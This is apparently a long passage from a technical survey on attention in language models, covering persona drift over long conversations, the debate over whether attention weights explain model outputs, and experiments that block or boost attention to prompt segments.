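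Alternatively, attention may drop mainly when someone else's words enter the context, as the cone theory suggests. The model's own reply would then leave the curve flat, but Xiang's Wikipedia passages would lower it, because they resemble a message from someone else more than a reply.

Two results count against this. The decline in code models occurred while they read their own programs. In a preliminary test, Xiang found that the trace faded at nearly the same rate when the model had written the continuation itself, although that test did not measure attention. A cleaner experiment would feed a chatbot the same 200 tokens once as its own reply and once as a user's message, and compare the attention of all heads in the two cases.

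### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. They had three open models play customers of a shop or an airline in $\tau$-bench, a simulation of customer service. At each turn, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which had the same history and the customer's original goal. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Over about ten turns, it fluctuated without a clear rise. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, and raised a judge model's ratings from about 2.8 to 3.4 on a five-point scale.

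To explain the level curve, Dongre and colleagues propose a restoring force that pulls the model back after it strays. In a second task, where a model had to keep to a fixed format while users asked for something else, they fitted the change from one turn to the next to the current divergence $D_t$:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}.$$

A negative $b$ means that high values tend to come down again. Without reminders, $b$ was −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and −1.43 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. But a series of independent random numbers around a fixed average also has a slope of −1, so the fit shows little more than that the values did not rise steadily over eight turns. With reminders, the estimated long-run level, $-a/b$, fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model.

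A flat curve over ten turns is also compatible with dilution. If all turns have the same length, a share that falls as $1/t$ halves between the first and second turns but loses only a tenth between the ninth and tenth, and a change that small is hard to see in noisy data.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) found drift that continued for longer. Four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD who told a friend about their school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 after four turns to 7.6 after 28, and was still falling at the end. Some of this decline could be natural, because a student who has already mentioned losing homework may have fewer symptoms left to describe.

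The two findings don't strictly conflict, as Leins and colleagues point out. One study measures distance from another model's predictions, and the other measures change since the start of the conversation. A customer-service agent also keeps asking about the order or the flight, which brings the customer's goal back into the conversation, whereas the friend never restated the student's symptoms.

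The interventions are more informative about attention decay, even though the researchers did not record attention. A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt, without a description of it, slowed the later decline by 22% to 27%, so the models could evidently still use the original description many turns later. Repeating the whole description slowed the decline by 35% to 38%.

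A separate model wrote an instruction naming the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong, and this instruction slowed the drift by 87%. A fresh copy of the description should have come closer to that result if lost attention were the only problem. The comparison somewhat favours the specific instruction, because the model that wrote it used the same symptom ratings that the researchers used to measure success.

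### Differences that length does not explain

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked drift along a direction in a model's activations that separates its usual assistant character from other characters. In conversations of up to 15 turns, three models drifted only slightly when the topic was coding or writing. All three moved much further from the assistant character when the topic was emotional problems or the nature of AI. The number of turns alone can't explain this difference, or why prohibitions weakened but requirements held as the conversation grew in the debugging experiments mentioned in the first section.

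Drift also varies between models. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost at once, others only after tens of steps, and one stayed nearly level in tests of up to 1,500 steps. The sessions were far longer than 15 turns, which may be why some models drifted substantially even though the topic was code.

If dilution were the main cause, shortening the context should help. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps lasting instructions in full at the start of the context, compresses the model's old replies and drops irrelevant turns. This raised ratings on multi-turn benchmarks by about one point out of ten. But it also removes distracting and mistaken text, so the gain need not come from the instructions receiving a larger share of attention. In *ContextEcho*, ordinary context compaction did not reliably reset the drift.

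*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses an explanation that doesn't rely on attention decay. Under this explanation, training only loosely defines the assistant's character, and without a human partner the model settles into the manner that training reinforced most. That manner doesn't have to appear in the prompt, so attention to the prompt could stay level while the model's character changed.

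## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large influence

A token can have a large attention weight but little effect on what the model writes. In 2019 researchers argued over how common this is, mostly using evidence from small text classifiers. Their arguments apply only partly to chatbots, but they explain why a plot of attention weights alone can't show what caused an answer.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

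People who use an attention plot to say why a model produced its output are treating the plot as an explanation. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. An explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge will rely on it.

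A bright cell under "thirty" in the returns policy is plausible because a person would look there too, but that doesn't show that the model relied on that word. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human ratings from tests of faithfulness. They also reject usefulness as evidence. If a heatmap highlighted random content words when the model was right and random punctuation when it was wrong, users would make better decisions with it, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

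Any test of faithfulness needs assumptions about what it means for a model to reason in a certain way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that tests of heatmaps usually rely on the assumptions that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The second often fails. If the support assistant can read the figure from "thirty" in the policy or from "30" in its own sentence, removing either one alone may not change the answer, even though removing both does. A heatmap can't show this dependence because it gives each token a single score.

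Because no method is likely to pass such tests on every input, Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input. The problem remains open. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

### The case against attention

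The dispute began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). In the paper's main model, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Each text therefore has one set of attention weights.

They compared these weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and the change in output when the word is left out. Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how well two rankings agree, is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had a $\tau$ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leaving words out. On posts about hockey and baseball, all the values were between 0.05 and 0.14. The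 two other measures usually agreed better with each other than with attention, so noise among unimportant words is unlikely to fully explain attention's low agreement with them. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention's agreement with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights. For one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" produced the same score of 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. For each text, the researchers also looked for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, these weights were almost as different from the originals as possible. Notes on patients whom the model classified as diabetic were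 an exception, because a few words in these notes are nearly conclusive, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

These results are evidence against the usual reading of a heatmap. If attention to "waste" had produced the negative verdict, moving that attention elsewhere should have weakened the verdict, but it did not.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test, checking only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter to the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors came from. Their classifiers sorted documents into five or ten classes, and the main version attended to whole sentences in its last attention layer. Removing the sentence with the largest weight and rescaling the others changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. Removing a random sentence changed it even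 less often, so the weights did carry some information about importance. The figures may be low partly because several sentences in a document often point to the same class.

Serrano and Smith removed items one after another, ordered by either attention or gradient, until the model's decision changed. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, documents where the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without such an encoder, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the mixing is much of the problem, since it makes a weight on one word's vector partly a weight on other words.

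### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence that attention agrees weakly with other measures, but not the argument that attention fails as an explanation because different weights can give the same prediction. A network learns its attention layer together with its other layers, so weights inserted by hand don't come from any trained model. The average film review has 179 words, and it is unsurprising that many combinations of 179 weights produce the same single score, especially if the search can start afresh for each review. Finding other weights that give the same prediction doesn't show that the model used them. On this view, attention can provide one explanation of a prediction even if others are possible.

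They proposed stricter tests. One retrains the model with uniform attention weights to see whether it needs learned ones. The model hardly needed them on two news datasets. One of these was the set of hockey and baseball posts, where attention had agreed least with the other measures, so that low agreement is weak evidence about models that depend on attention.

Another test gives the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the original weights mark important words, they should help this model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while its attention weights differ as much as possible from the original's, and gave its weights to the simpler model. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

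| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Original model, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, original's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
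| Simple model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every task, the original's weights helped the simple model more than weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much less useful, except on the anaemia task. The original weights therefore seem to contain information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show that the original model relied on those words. Its attention layer also works on vectors from a network that has read the whole text, so the weights may pass some of that network's conclusion to the simple model.

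The adversary's results support the critics. On film reviews it scored 0.905, as good as the original model, even though its attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615 out of a possible 0.693. The objection to inserting weights by hand doesn't apply, because the adversary is a trained model that works on all the reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such results should worry anyone who hopes to find the one faithful explanation in attention.

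A third test used eight copies of the same model, each trained from a different random starting point. On the diabetes notes, attention for the negative class varied a great deal between these ordinary models, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable. A heatmap from one of these models may therefore be a poor description of how such models solve the task in general.

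### Different weights, same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and shows that they often aren't.

Suppose each of a head's value vectors contains one number. A prompt token has the value 2, and two generated tokens have the values 1 and 3. With weights of 0.8 on the prompt token and 0.1 on each of the others, the head's output is $1.6 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 2$. With weights of 0.1 on the prompt token and 0.45 on each of the others, it is $0.2 + 0.45 + 1.35 = 2$. The prompt's share of attention is 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, but every later layer receives the same input.

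In general, let $\delta_j$ be the change to the weight on token $j$. The output stays the same, and the weights still sum to one, if

$$\sum_j \delta_j\, v_j W_O = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0.$$

If each value vector has $d$ numbers, these conditions amount to at most $d+1$ independent equations. With $n$ tokens, there are at least $n-d-1$ independent ways to change the weights. The softmax makes every weight positive, and a small enough change keeps them all positive. In BERT, $d$ is 64. A head of that size with 4,000 visible tokens would have at least 3,935 independent ways to redistribute its attention without affecting its output.

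Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, BERT's effective and raw attention were identical up to 64 tokens and then diverged as the text grew longer. The large peak on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention, as one would expect of an attention sink. But effective weights can be negative, so they are not shares, and a prompt share calculated from them would be hard to interpret. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction whose weights remain a probability distribution.

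The argument applies once a context has at least two more tokens than a value vector has numbers, which includes almost any chatbot conversation. But in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out that the argument ignores how a head produces its weights. The head's queries and keys must also be able to generate any alternative weights, and short query and key vectors limit the possible patterns. For film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, the researchers used Brunner and colleagues' method to construct 1,000 alternative sets of weights per review, and the head could not have produced any of them. They conclude that attention is more identifiable than it first appeared, though still not reliably unique. Because they built their alternatives at random, the experiment doesn't rule out others that the head could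 produce.

Part of a large attention weight may make no difference to anything the model computes afterwards. This identifiability problem doesn't cast doubt on the recorded weights, because the head computes one particular set in any given run.

### From classifiers to text generation

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that the critics had generalised from an unusual case. The team shuffled the learned attention weights in models for several tasks. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.6%. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 75.7% to 34.7%, close to chance for three labels. In translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 31.3 to 1.6.

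In their account, attention in a single-text classifier acts as a gate that lets some words through more than others, and the model can work without it. In the other tasks, the weights also depend on a second text or on what the model has written so far. A chatbot computes a new query at each step, so it resembles the translation model more than the film review classifier. But shuffling changes all the weights at once, so the collapse shows that the model needs its attention in roughly the right places, not whether the token with the largest weight has the most influence.

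The defence of attention is stronger for chatbots because a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, not a single score, so an arbitrary change to the weights is less likely to leave the whole output unchanged. But other features of chatbots strengthen the criticism. Serrano and Smith found attention least informative after an encoder had mixed information between words, and every transformer layer after the first works on vectors mixed in this way. A large weight on a generated token may therefore bring in information that the token's vector picked up from the prompt in an earlier layer. Hundreds of other heads may also supply the same information, or later layers may not use it.

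The influence of attention also depends on when it occurs, because each token the model generates becomes part of its input. Suppose one head puts half of its attention on "thirty" at the step that produces "30", and none at the other 199 steps of the answer. Its average weight on "thirty" is 0.0025, although that one step may have determined the return date. At later steps, the head could attend heavily to the policy with little effect, because the figure is already in the answer.

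Influence is also harder to measure in generated text. Serrano and Smith judged influence by whether the model's decision changed, but warned that this test would be too crude for language modelling, where almost anything might change the next word. Changes in probability are more informative, but a researcher must then decide how large a change counts as influence.

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied a newer design, a model with 0.6 billion parameters in which softmax weights set how much each layer takes from each earlier stage of the network. In the feedforward parts, the current state received 60% of the weight and the original token vectors 23%. Yet removing the current state lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.25, while removing the original vectors lowered it by 6.38. These weights cover stages of the network instead of tokens,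 and the test was a synthetic look-up task, so the result is only indirect evidence about attention to prompts. It does show that a source with a larger explicit, learned softmax weight can have a much smaller causal effect than a source with a smaller one.

### The message that drew the most attention

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, compared attention with behaviour in Qwen3.5-4B, a model that generates text. They gave it tasks that required a command-line tool, but the tool always returned an error. They defined the resulting "functional collapse" as at least five attempts and unusually high uncertainty about the next token. Once the model reached this state, they inserted one of five messages, or none, and recorded whether the model gave up. They ran each of the 50 tasks under all six conditions, for 300 episodes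 in total.

The table shows the attention mass from the last 50 generated tokens to each of five messages, averaged over heads. One message reassured the model in the first person and told it that it could stop. Another contained the same words in random order. The other three were a technical notice, a first-person version of that notice, and an impersonal version of the reassurance.

| Message | Words | Attention mass | Episodes abandoned |
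|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person, scrambled | 36 | 0.548 | 8% |

The scrambled message drew the most attention, but the model gave up no more often than it did with no message, and it made about as many attempts. Santana and Vico attribute the attention ranking to how surprising the wording was. Among the four coherent messages, however, the ranking also matches their length, and the attention mass per word is nearly constant at 0.010 to 0.012. Comparing the scrambled and unscrambled reassurance is more informative because both contain the same words.

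The attention figures come from the 36 tasks in which all five messages appeared. The model has 24 layers with linear attention and eight with full attention, and the researchers measured only the last full-attention layer. The ranking of the messages might differ in other layers. With 50 tasks per condition, the researchers could also have missed a small effect of the scrambled message on behaviour.

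Santana and Vico conclude that a high attention mass is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in behaviour. Their data support the claim that it is not sufficient, since nonsense can attract attention without giving the model anything to act on. The data don't establish that it is unnecessary, because the one message that clearly changed behaviour also had a substantial mass of 0.427. Showing that would require a message that changed behaviour while receiving very little attention.

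### What a plot supports on its own

A plot of attention during the kettle conversation could show that certain heads put most of their weight on the returns policy when the assistant writes "30". This describes where those heads attend, in one model and on the texts tested. The plot can also show when the weight changes, for example that it rises just before "30" and falls afterward. Neither finding needs a further experiment if the labels, the alignment of steps and the treatment of sinks are correct.

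"The assistant took the figure from the policy" is a causal claim, which the plot can only suggest. The suggestion is still useful because it narrows a search over hundreds of heads and thousands of tokens to one passage and one step. The claim can also be tested. If the policy in the prompt had said fourteen days, "14" should have become more likely at that step. Before testing this, a researcher can reword the customer's question and plot the attention again. If the answer stays the same but the peak disappears, the peak is probably a poor place to start.

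## Testing a reading by changing the attention

To test whether the support assistant took the figure "30" from the returns policy, a researcher can change the attention while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. This can damage the model, however, and damage is easy to mistake for confirmation. A sound test has six steps:

1. Predict which output should change, at which step and in which direction. If the assistant reads the figure from the policy, hiding the policy at that step should make "30" less likely.
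2. Block the policy, so that it receives no attention, or boost it, so that it receives more.
3. Record the attention again to confirm that the policy's attention mass moved.
4. Do the same to a control segment of equal length, such as a warranty notice elsewhere in the prompt. This should have little effect on "30".
5. Vary the strength of the change. A real effect usually grows with it, at least at first.
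6. Check that the answer is still fluent and that the model still predicts ordinary text well.

Even a test that passes all six doesn't prove that the model works this way in normal use. The defenders of attention argued in 2019 that weights a researcher inserts by hand may be ones the trained model would never produce. Small changes are less open to this objection than large ones.

### Blocking and boosting

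Gupta and colleagues distinguish lazy blocking from total blocking. Lazy blocking sets the current token's attention weights on a segment to zero in every head and layer. This cuts the direct path, but the segment's content can still reach the current token through earlier tokens that attended to the segment. Total blocking also sets the weights on the segment to zero for all other tokens after it, so none of them can pass its content on.

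Suppose the assistant has written "You can return it within 30 days" and is about to give the last date. Lazy blocking of the policy leaves the vectors at those words unchanged, including anything they absorbed from the policy. Total blocking removes that information, but the model can still use the written "30". Total blocking also takes more computation, because the software must recompute the cached keys and values of every token after the segment. Deleting the segment from the cache takes less, but the later tokens' cached keys and values keep any information they absorbed from it.

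To boost a segment, Gupta and colleagues multiply its attention weights by a factor $\beta$ and rescale all the weights so that they again sum to one. If the segment's mass was $M$, it becomes

$$M' = \frac{\beta M}{(1-M) + \beta M}.$$

If a segment has a mass of 0.10 and the boost factor is 3, its new mass is $0.30/(0.90+0.30) = 0.25$. The effective factor is therefore 2.5, not 3, and the mass on everything else falls from 0.90 to 0.75. Because no mass can exceed 1, the effective factor for this segment can't exceed 10, however large $\beta$ is.

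Within one layer, this is equivalent to adding $\ln\beta$ to the segment's scores before the softmax, which researchers call a logit bias. A boost factor of 3 corresponds to a bias of 1.10, and a bias of 2 to a factor of 7.4. (Split-softmax, described earlier, is a related way to boost a prompt.)

The formula holds for a single head, and applying it to an average over heads overstates the result. Suppose one head puts 0.20 of its attention on the segment and another puts none, for an average of 0.10. With $\beta = 3$, their masses become 0.43 and 0, which average 0.21, but applying the formula to the original average gives 0.25. Later layers also compute new queries from the changed vectors, so the researcher should measure the new mass instead of relying on the formula.

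Boosting a control segment of equal length by the same factor may still shift much less attention. If the policy has an attention mass of 0.10 and the warranty notice 0.02, a boost by a factor of 3 adds 0.15 to the policy but only 0.04 to the notice. The notice needs a factor of about 10 to gain 0.15 as well. Xiang's placebo test matched the length of the prompt and the size of the boost, but not necessarily the amount of attention mass shifted.

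### Naming a fruit and solving a puzzle

Gupta and colleagues gave four vision-language models two tasks to complete in one response. Each of 938 pictures showed one of 11 kinds of fruit and came with text containing an arithmetic puzzle. The models had to write "The fruit in the image is" and its name, then "The answer to the math puzzle is" and a number. Because the puzzle had nothing to do with the picture, the models could name the fruit correctly only by using the picture or by guessing.

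Attention to the picture peaked when the models named the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when they answered it. Attention to the instruction rose when the models switched tasks, and attention to their own output increased throughout. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the order of the peaks reversed too. In another test with two questions about one chart, attention to the image rose once for each answer, so attention to an image does not always decline steadily during a response.

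Given these patterns, blocking the picture just before the fruit's name should reduce accuracy, but blocking it during the opening words should not. The table shows how often the models named the fruit correctly. Its first row shows how much more attention the picture received at the fruit's name than during the opening words.

| | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
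|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in attention to the picture | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Accuracy without blocking | 65.1% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Lazy blocking at the name | 6.4% | 33.4% | 36.1% | 46.7% |
| Total blocking at the name | 31.1% | 15.0% | 37.3% | 28.5% |
| Total blocking in the opening words | 69.1% | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.5% |

The prediction held in all four models. The drop under lazy blocking follows the same order as the rise in attention, from largest in LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B to smallest in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but the drop under total blocking does not. This difference makes sense because lazy blocking cuts only the direct path, which is the path the current token's attention weights describe. Four models are too few to establish the relationship.

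In both 7B models, total blocking did much more harm than lazy blocking, so some information about the picture must have reached the fruit's name by relay. Because Qwen2.5-VL puts the picture last, only formatting tokens and the answer's opening words could have relayed it. In the 7B version, this relay accounted for 18 percentage points. A researcher who used only lazy blocking would have underestimated how much that model depended on the picture.

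Accuracy under total blocking did not fall to zero, partly because the models guessed. LLaVA-OneVision 7B answered "banana" for 579 of the 938 pictures, and 93 of its 139 correct answers were apples or bananas. The 0.5B version used nouns from the puzzle in about half of its responses, such as "The fruit in the image is cats". Qwen2.5-VL 7B responded about 44% of the time that there was no fruit or no image.

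The Qwen models sometimes recovered after the blocked step, with phrases such as "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges", which counted as correct. An accuracy figure alone would not show these differences. The smallest model scored higher under total blocking than under lazy blocking, because lazy blocking led to more denials and borrowed nouns.

### Losing the second task or losing the sentence

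The researchers also blocked attention to other segments in LLaVA-OneVision 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 3B. The models solved only about 4% of the puzzles even without blocking, so the useful measure is how often they attempted an answer. Blocking attention to the instruction when the models reached the end of their first sentence cut that rate from about 84% to 0.2% in one model and 1.2% in the other. The models named the fruit as accurately as before and then stopped. Because the loss was so specific and the text was otherwise fluent, this is good evidence that the models needed the instruction at that point to begin the second task.

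Blocking the models' own output at every step had a different effect. LLaVA-OneVision 7B gave an answer about the fruit in only 25.9% of cases, down from 93.8%, and often produced loops such as "The fruit in the fruit in the fruit". Qwen2.5-VL 3B still answered in 67.5% of cases, but neither model reached the puzzle more than 3% of the time. This shows that the models need access to their earlier words to write a sentence at all, but not that those words contained particular information about the fruit or the puzzle.

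None of these tests used a control segment of equal length. Comparing the opening words with the fruit name controls for the segment, because the picture is the same in both, but the segments compared with each other range from a single token to thousands. Because the answer format was fixed, the researchers also knew when to block. In free text, they would first have to work out when the model was about to use the information.

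### A boost at the right moment

For the boosting test, the researchers used pictures with captions that misstated how two objects were arranged. The models had to report both versions, for example that the picture shows a horse behind a truck but the caption puts it in front. LLaVA-OneVision 7B attended mostly to the caption even when describing the picture, whereas Qwen2.5-VL 7B attended to whichever one it was describing. The plots therefore suggested that a boost would help LLaVA-OneVision more.

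In one condition, the researchers boosted attention to the picture throughout the answer. In the other, they boosted attention to the relevant source only at the first token that described the arrangement. The table shows how often a model got both versions right.

| Model | No boost | Picture boosted throughout | Relevant source boosted at the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 21.3% | 8.6% | 49.8% |
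| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 28.5% | 16.5% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50.7% | 16.1% | 53.4% |

LLaVA-OneVision gained 28.5 points and Qwen2.5-VL 7B gained 2.7, as the plots had suggested. This is the study's strongest result, because the attention pattern showed in advance which model had a problem and where. Boosting attention to the picture throughout the answer showed that more attention to it is not helpful in itself. It would also be useful to test a boost to an irrelevant segment at the same step.

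These boosts were large. For LLaVA-OneVision, the relevant source had an average mass of 0.0756 and $\beta$ was 50, so the formula gives a new mass of 0.80. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a mass of 0.0718 and a $\beta$ of 200 give 0.94. The true averages after the boost were probably somewhat lower, because the mass differs between heads.

Gupta and colleagues report that the exact boost factor hardly matters, since LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy varied by at most 1.1 points for $\beta$ between 20 and 100. But the effective factor rises only from 8.2 to 11.8 over that range, because the segment already has most of the attention. They tested no values between 1 and 20, where most of the change in attention mass occurs, so we don't know whether accuracy rises gradually with $\beta$ or jumps at some point.

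### More attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation collect information from nearby words and pass it on to later ones. In OPT-1.3B, replacing the prepositions before a missing word generally harmed prediction of that word more than replacing the same number of content words, at distances of 30 to 90 tokens. If attention to such function words carries the information, increasing that attention should improve predictions.

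They added a logit bias of up to 2 to every function word, in all heads and layers. They report that at the strongest setting, attention to function words five places back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The table gives the effects in percentage points, and positive numbers are improvements. Each seed is a separate run with a different random sample.

| Model | Seeds | Largest effects | Result |
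|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | +0.33 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | – | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | −5.03 | Harmful |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 and −1.53 | Better at short distances, slightly worse at long ones |

For OPT-1.3B, the average effect was +1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and −0.3 at distances of 40 to 90. Dangal and Shakya put the net effect at about zero. They conclude that function words matter because of what their vectors contain rather than how much attention they receive. In support, they found that adding commas between clauses harmed predictions less than adding random content words. However, they added the content words at random places, so location may explain part of the difference. A new comma also gives the model an extra position at which to compute something, whereas a bias only changes how much later tokens attend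 to existing positions.

The null results are weaker than they look. Dangal and Shakya checked the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although the relay should matter most at 40 to 90. Even at five tokens, the rise of 16% to 24% is surprisingly small. A bias of 2 multiplies a weight by 7.4 before rescaling, so in a single head, a rise that small would require function words to have about 80% of the attention already. The starting value for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, is also the average weight the paper gives for all tokens five places back. Perhaps the check averaged over all tokens instead of function words alone. If so, it doesn't show how much the attention to function words rose.

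The weakest bias, 0.1, harmed LLaMA-3.2-3B the most, which doesn't fit well with harm simply increasing with the bias and may be noise from having only two seeds. The paper uses "degradation" for both attention and predictions, so it isn't entirely clear what the percentage points measure. The models were all base models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, working on up to 512 tokens of English Wikipedia text. The results are therefore evidence against one crude way of increasing attention in small models, but they don't show that redirecting attention never works.

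Dangal and Shakya also compared falling attention with memory for facts. In a test where a model had to prefer the right name to three distractors, LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 35.5% and OPT-1.3B scored 36.0% at a distance of 10 tokens. At 80 tokens they scored 58.5% and 84.0%. LLaMA's attention fell more steeply with distance, so its lower score is what one would expect if attention mattered, although Dangal and Shakya say the result is the opposite of what one would predict from attention.

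The better evidence for their view is that both models became more accurate as the distance grew, while average attention fell. Even this evidence is uncertain, because changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

### Searching for the bias that produces an answer

A logit bias had a much clearer effect in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers hid three sentences in a long text, each giving a different password: "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model normally answered "Yin". As the researchers raised the bias on the second sentence, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, the probability of "Yin" fell, and the answer changed. General damage is an unlikely explanation because the shift was gradual and favoured the password in the biased sentence.

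They then reversed the procedure. Their method, Attention Bias Optimization, starts from the answer and searches for the biases that make it most likely. Each input token $i$ has one bias $\alpha_i$, which applies in all heads and layers. The search minimises

$$-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term rewards biases that make the answer more likely, and the second penalises large biases, so that only useful tokens should receive them. The resulting biases serve as importance scores.

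To test the scores, the researchers hid a password in irrelevant text and measured how much of the total score fell on the system prompt, the password sentence and the question. For LLaMA-2-7B with 1,000 tokens, the method's share was 41.8%. AT2, the attribution method that learns a coefficient for each head, reached 21.2%, and equal scores for all tokens would give 7.5%. With 4,000 tokens, the three figures were 18.8%, 6.6% and 1.9%. The method is clearly better than the alternatives, but it still assigns most of the score to irrelevant text.

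A more direct test deleted the tokens with the lowest scores. When only 5% of the input was left, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of questions correctly if this method had selected the remaining tokens and 36.2% if AT2 had.

The biases identify tokens that could push the model towards an answer if they received more attention, but those tokens may not have contributed to the original answer. In the test with three passwords, a bias on the second sentence changed the model's answer from "Yin" to "Vin".

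Zhang and colleagues also used biases to correct mistakes in arithmetic problems. In one problem, a quarter of the remaining students took jazz dance, but the model calculated a quarter of all students. A bias on "remaining" corrected the answer from 55% to 60%. The same approach fixed 45 of 50 problems. The researchers had selected problems the model had misread and chosen the critical words by hand, so the 90% success rate does not estimate how many errors in general come from poor attention. Applying an equal bias to another word in each problem would show how many answers change merely because the model's attention was disturbed.

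### When 2% matters as much as 94%

In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) compared attention profiles with the effect of masking the same context. They adapted Google's Gemma 2 2B to label abusive comments, without changing the model's parameters, using three methods: a long instruction written by automated search, learned vectors placed before the input, and extra learned keys and values for every layer. All three improved the labelling.

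In one model, 20 learned input vectors received 25.2% of the attention in layer 7 but only 2.1% in the last layer. In another, the extra keys and values reached 94.0%. Masking either context removed the whole improvement and returned the model to its original accuracy. Judging by the last layer alone, a researcher would have dismissed the input vectors as nearly irrelevant. They had probably already passed their information to other tokens in earlier layers. (The two models also differed in their random seed and in how many vectors they had learned, so the figures don't show which method attracts more attention in general.)

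The written instruction had about 1,850 tokens. Attention concentrated on the task statement at the beginning and the format rule at the end, and little went to the detailed label criteria between them. Masking the whole instruction reduced accuracy to slightly below the original level. This confirms that the model used the instruction, but it doesn't show whether the model ignored the criteria. Testing whether the criteria could be deleted to save space would require masking them separately.

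Aleksandrov and colleagues also tested a placebo, which was padding of the same length with no useful content. The padding made performance worse, yet it changed the model's vectors in a similar way. In layer 6, a shift common to all examples made up 95% of the change for padding and 96% to 98% for the three adaptations. A large internal change therefore doesn't show that a prompt helps.

### Rescoring a fixed answer

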